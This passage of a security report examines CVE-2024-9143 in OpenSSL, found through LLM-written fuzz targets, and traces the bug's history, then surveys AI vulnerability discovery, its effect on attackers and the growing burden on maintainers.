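| Score | 4.3 (Medium) | 3.7 (Low) |
| Difficulty of attack | Low | High |
| Access needed beforehand | Low | None |
| Effect on integrity of data | Low | None |
| Effect on availability | None | Low |

Red Hat's assessment fits the advisory better. A crash affects availability, but CISA scored the bug as having no effect on it, and an attack that requires an unusual application is hard to carry out. Neither score includes remote code execution, which would have raised it a lot. The bug did not affect Red Hat's Linux distribution, because Red Hat has never enabled binary curves in it. It also did not affect the FIPS modules, the versions of OpenSSL's cryptographic code certified for US government use.

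CISA recorded no known exploitation, but it did so on the day of the advisory, too early to be strong evidence. CIRCL also lists a September 2026 forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which puts the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 5.8%, higher than for roughly 93% of vulnerabilities. EPSS is a statistical model based on general features of a vulnerability and its publicity, and it doesn't analyze whether an attacker can reach the code. OpenSSL's explanation of why the bad value can't arrive through normal channels is better evidence of the risk.

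Google called OpenSSL "a critical piece of software", which is fair for a library that so much of the internet depends on, but some accounts wrongly apply the word to the bug itself. A critical vulnerability scores at least 9.0 on the CVSS scale, and this bug scored lower.

### Was the bug two decades old?

Google wrote that the vulnerability had "likely been present for two decades". The source code supports a slightly lower figure.

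The reduction loop is older than the bug. Shantz and Stebila's *bn_gf2m.c* (2002), which Sun Microsystems contributed to OpenSSL, already had a loop that stopped only at 0. At the time, the conversion function rejected any polynomial without a constant term, and every list ended in 0, so the loop always stopped. The list had to end that way, according to a comment in the code.

OpenSSL's change log for the file records a new list format on 18 June 2006. Stebila had submitted the change to make the code more generally useful. A comparison of older and newer OpenSSL code on Chromium's code-review site shows that lists now ended in -1 and that the conversion function no longer rejected a missing constant term. The reduction function still stopped only at 0, and only the type of one of its parameters changed.

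These are the successive versions of the check, each of which makes the conversion fail:

```c
if (BN_is_zero(a) || !BN_is_bit_set(a, 0)) return 0;  /* original */
if (BN_is_zero(a)) return 0;                          /* new format */
if (!BN_is_odd(a)) return 0;                          /* 2024 fix */
```

The first and third lines reject the same numbers, since zero is even. So Dukhovni's main correction restored a check that OpenSSL once had.

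The comparison covers a whole OpenSSL update, so it doesn't prove which commit removed the check. It was almost certainly the 2006 commit, whose log entry is the only one that describes a change of format. That makes the bug about 18 years old when Google reported it. The bug reached users some time after that commit, since Apple's copy of the OpenSSL 0.9.8 source still contains the original check.

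Developers also fixed other bugs nearby without adding the missing check. They fixed a possible infinite loop in the same reduction function in 2008, and CVE-2015-1788 elsewhere in the file in 2015.

### Could existing fuzz targets have found it?

Google also claimed that the bug "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans". It did not publish a test of this, but the claim is plausible because a target that passes certificates, or keys in the standard encoding, to OpenSSL can never produce a polynomial without a constant term. Finding the bug requires a target that passes such a polynomial directly to the low-level functions.

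Such a target is not especially hard to write. `EC_GROUP_new_curve_GF2m`, one of the affected functions, takes the field polynomial and the curve's two coefficients as plain numbers, and OpenSSL's new test calls it in a few lines. A programmer could have written one at any time since 2006 had they thought the function worth fuzzing.

People had come close to finding the bug before. Dukhovni's note on the fix mentions an earlier report of "a closely related issue", which dongbeiouba's 2025 copy of *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse* identifies as OpenSSL issue 19826. The note does not describe that issue or how it was related, so it does not establish that the earlier reporter had found the same out-of-bounds access. Still, the earlier report makes the discovery less surprising than Google's announcement suggested, since the announcement did not mention it.

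The developers of LibreSSL, the OpenBSD project's separate version of OpenSSL, fixed an off-by-one error in this code's `BN_GF2m_poly2arr` function in November 2022, according to OpenBSD's change log. They deleted the whole 1,268-line file, with the comment "It won't be missed," in April 2023, more than a year before Google's report.

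## What did it change in the search for vulnerabilities, and does it also help attackers?

In November 2024, Google called CVE-2024-9143 "one of the first vulnerabilities in a critical piece of software" that LLMs had discovered. "One of the first" is accurate, since generated fuzz targets had exposed bugs in the widely used libraries cJSON and libplist by January 2024. Shortly before the announcement, another Google system, Big Sleep, had also found an exploitable memory bug in SQLite.

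"Discovered by LLMs" describes Big Sleep better than OSS-Fuzz-gen, because Big Sleep's model looks for the bug itself, while OSS-Fuzz-gen's model only wrote the fuzz target.

### Writing tests and reading code

Even with a target written by an LLM, a fuzzer mostly finds bugs that crash the program or set off a sanitizer. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a different kind of bug, which OpenSSL fixed in its release of 1 December 2026. A flaw in checking a server's name could let an attacker impersonate the server. A program that accepts the wrong server keeps running, so a fuzzer won't detect the error unless somebody has written a check for the right answer.

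Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, argue that such logic bugs often take several steps of reasoning to trigger and give a fuzzer no distinctive feedback. They criticize most LLM-assisted tools for using the model as a helper, which fairly describes OSS-Fuzz-gen. Their own agents start from a past bug, work out its root cause and look for related bugs.

A model that reads code can give a convincing explanation of a bug that doesn't exist, so Google has Big Sleep write a test case for each bug it reports.

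Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, which combines the two methods by adding LLM agents to the Java fuzzer Jazzer. On the team's benchmark, Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had missed, because the agents could work out inputs that random mutation was unlikely to produce.

### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, is the best comparison of the two approaches. It compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a conventional fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and has no connection with OSS-Fuzz-gen, so the comparison doesn't test LLM-written fuzz targets.

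Both tools check new code automatically. Fuzzilli runs all the time and usually picks up a change within hours, while Big Sleep reviews new commits once a day. Which tool did better from April to September 2026 depends on what one counts:

| Reports | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Labeled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

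Big Sleep's first total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities include many duplicates, because one bug can cause crashes in slightly different places and the reporting system then files it twice. Nearly half of Big Sleep's vulnerability reports passed the last filter, compared with about a fifth of Fuzzilli's. Fuzzilli didn't necessarily waste more of the developers' time, since the system closed some duplicates before anyone looked at them. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie.

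The specific bugs that the tools reported overlapped by 25%. Comparing reported bugs tends to underestimate the overlap, probably because developers may fix a bug after one tool reports it and before the other finds it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. Even at 60%, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both.

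He did not compare costs, because Google had not tuned either system for cost per bug. V8 is also an unusual subject because it has a specialized fuzzer and has been tested for years. A small C library with one old fuzz target might give a very different result.

### Later AI finds in OpenSSL

In OpenSSL itself, most of the AI-credited discoveries since 2024 have come from other organizations. AISLE, a security company, sells an autonomous system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Its co-founder Stanislav Fort explained in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that people choose the targets and supervise, but do not look for the bugs themselves. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.)

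| OpenSSL advisory | Vulnerabilities | Credits to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | AISLE 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | AISLE 12 |
| April 2026 | 7 | AISLE 5, one of them shared with Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 18 | Anthropic or its Claude model 8, AISLE 2 |

The first three rows are from *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026), and the last is from OpenSSL's 9 June advisory (OpenSSL, 2026). That advisory lists no credits to Google or OSS-Fuzz.

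The credits are imperfect evidence of what AI did. Seven of Anthropic's eight credits in June name an employee, Alex Gaynor, without saying which tools he used, and only one mentions Claude. AISLE claimed all twelve vulnerabilities in January, but OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits at least one of them jointly to a researcher from another company.

Still, some of these bugs were much more serious than CVE-2024-9143. OpenSSL rated one of the January bugs High, along with the June bug found with Claude. Three of the January bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, and according to the AISLE post quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), people had fuzzed this code for millions of processor hours.

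The pace of OpenSSL vulnerability disclosures has kept rising. *OpenSSLの脆弱性* (面, 2026), a post on a Japanese security blog, lists one further vulnerability in August 2026, 14 in September and 16 in December. By the year in the CVE number, OpenSSL had 14 vulnerabilities for 2025 and has at least 58 for 2026. Most were of low severity. Much of the affected code is old, so the increase is probably due to more people looking for vulnerabilities.

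### What became of OSS-Fuzz-gen

In November 2024, Google planned to build the framework into OSS-Fuzz as a regular feature that would find and patch vulnerabilities from end to end. When Ecosyste.ms copied the public repository in September 2025, the project was still open, but its list of discoveries had grown by only four since the announcement. The newest models it listed as supported were Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024.

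The repository continued to attract interest. It had 1,047 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in January 2025, and SourcePulse's *oss-fuzz-gen* later counted 1,399. Stars don't show how many people run the software. Its influence is easier to see in the research that builds on it or competes with it, including the false-alarm filter by Amusuo and colleagues. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national incident response team, is testing a related idea in a prototype, fuzzlab, which combines fuzzers with an LLM and agents and starts a fuzzing campaign from a single command.

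### The argument over attackers

Google presented the framework as a way to "strengthen the arsenal of defenders everywhere" and to find bugs before attackers do. Anyone can use it for free. OSS-Fuzz tests projects continuously and, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Brings AI Magic to Fuzz Testing With Eye-Opening Results*, alerts their developers privately. Fort also sees a benefit for defenders, calling it "unambiguously good" that more serious teams are searching OpenSSL, because they find and fix more vulnerabilities before anyone can exploit them.

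Bruce Schneier, a security writer, expects LLMs' ability to find vulnerabilities to serve "both offense and defense." Commenters on his post disagreed about which side gains more. Celos argued that it mostly helps attackers, because no LLM finds every vulnerability and an attacker who keeps trying "to get lucky just once" can use whatever the defenders missed. Clive Robinson added that attackers can concentrate on one weak point, while developers, often with fewer resources, have to cover the whole program.

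Another commenter, Spellucci, replied that a vulnerability is of little use to attackers once developers have fixed it. This is the strongest point in the defenders' favor, because each fix is permanent and available to every user. But lurker pointed out that many successful attacks happen after a fix comes out but before the victim installs it.

OpenSSL's records support one part of the argument that these tools help attackers, which is that when one team can find a bug, others often can too. AISLE reported CVE-2026-28386 on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic independently reported the same bug 63 days later. Four reporters sent OpenSSL another of the June bugs between 12 March and 28 May. An attacker with similar tools could presumably have found these bugs too, so leaving them undiscovered would not have been safe, and fixing such bugs slowly isn't safe either.

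Defenders can check code before it ships, an advantage attackers can't copy. Fort reports that OpenSSL's maintainers use AISLE's system on proposed changes, and that in 2025 this stopped several vulnerabilities from reaching a release. Big Sleep's daily review of V8 has the same purpose. When a bug is caught at this stage, millions of users don't have to install an update to fix it. This advantage doesn't apply to the old code already on their machines.

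### Publishing the tool and restricting the model

Google released OSS-Fuzz-gen under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can use and modify it. Google kept the detailed experiment reports private because they "may contain undisclosed vulnerabilities." This denies attackers a ready-made list, but they could still run the framework on the same projects and repeat some of the work. Without the reports, outsiders also can't check Google's success rates.

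In April 2026, Anthropic instead restricted access to the model itself, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), this was meant to let them deal with long-standing bugs first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

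The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. OSS-Fuzz-gen is a set of prompts and scripts around models that anyone could already use, and it produces tests. Withholding it would have deprived volunteer maintainers of a free tool and done little to hinder a capable attacker. With Mythos, the model itself was the new capability. But the restriction mainly delayed general access to such a model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

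Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. His main example is the bug that AISLE reported 63 days before Anthropic. If he is right, restricting one model achieves less than it seems to. He concedes that one shared discovery can't settle the question. AISLE also has a product to sell. Two months after his post, the June advisory credited Anthropic with four times as many bugs as AISLE, although neither count measures the effort that went into the search.

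### Exploitation in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) measured what happened to vulnerabilities after disclosure. Greig (2026) reports the main figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Monthly disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

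Exploited vulnerabilities remain a tiny fraction of the total. Google's analysts see attackers exploiting serious, already public flaws faster, and don't attribute the increase to a large number of new zero-days. They think it "possible" that AI helps attackers by analyzing patches and announcements, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

A defender's discovery can end up helping attackers. For example, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more had joined within a week. OpenSSL published its fix for CVE-2024-9143 well before the next regular release. Doing the same for a flaw that attackers could easily reach would be risky.

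Other data is more reassuring. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise for the year. The catalog has its own rules for inclusion and also covers older vulnerabilities, which may explain why it differs from Google's count. The security firm VulnCheck found that vulnerabilities discovered with AI in the first half of 2026 were no more or less likely than others to be exploited, according to CyberScoop (2026). This finding doesn't show whether attackers use AI to exploit bugs that people found without it.

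Some attackers also use AI. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own errors probably hindered them, and the tool's developers have since fixed the flaw.

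Large companies with their own security staff seem to be in the best position. Google itself had found 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities counted in July 2026. Chrome also has paid engineers to fix them, unlike most OSS-Fuzz projects.

### AI-written fixes

AISLE's fixes in 2026 succeeded much more often than those from Google's early patching pipeline, which had a 15% success rate. OpenSSL accepted the company's fixes for 5 of the 12 January vulnerabilities, and for 10 of the 20 that AISLE had found by April.

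These percentages aren't directly comparable. Google's pipeline worked through a set of known bugs, while AISLE fixed bugs it had already found and understood. AISLE's staff also reviewed the patches for important projects, and OpenSSL's maintainers adapted some of its patches. For the bug that AISLE and Anthropic both reported, Fort credits the fix to AISLE alone, but OpenSSL's record also names Gaynor. Even so, getting half of its fixes into a heavily reviewed cryptography library is a strong result for AISLE.

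Established developers still write most of the fixes. AISLE or Anthropic staff shared the credit for only three of the 18 fixes in June. Viktor Dukhovni, who had fixed CVE-2024-9143, wrote or helped write four of them.

### The load on maintainers

Maintainers have to read every report before they can fix anything. Reports to OpenSSL rose from 9 a month to 70, and only 10% of reports lead to a published CVE, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Outpaces Remediation Efforts* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

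At first the main complaint was about worthless reports. The curl project, which develops a data-transfer tool, received so many that on 1 February 2026 it closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reports. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing a different problem in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The project was getting more reports than before, and they were better. Removing the reward may have discouraged the worst submissions, but the models were improving at the same time, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

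Willy Tarreau, a software developer, described a similar change in the reports sent to the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he recalls two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then around ten a week as AI-written junk arrived. In 2026 the list was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. He also saw daily cases of different people reporting the same bug, which he had never seen before.

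Google's experience was worse. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty program for its own open-source software, such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of the growing number of automated submissions were invalid. The pause doesn't apply to OSS-Fuzz, which sends reports from Google to outside projects.

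A cash reward gives people a reason to submit reports they haven't checked, which may be why Google's experience differs from Tarreau's. The Open Source Security Foundation is collecting advice and policy templates for projects dealing with such reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Google has promised an update on its own program in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it is directing researchers to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.
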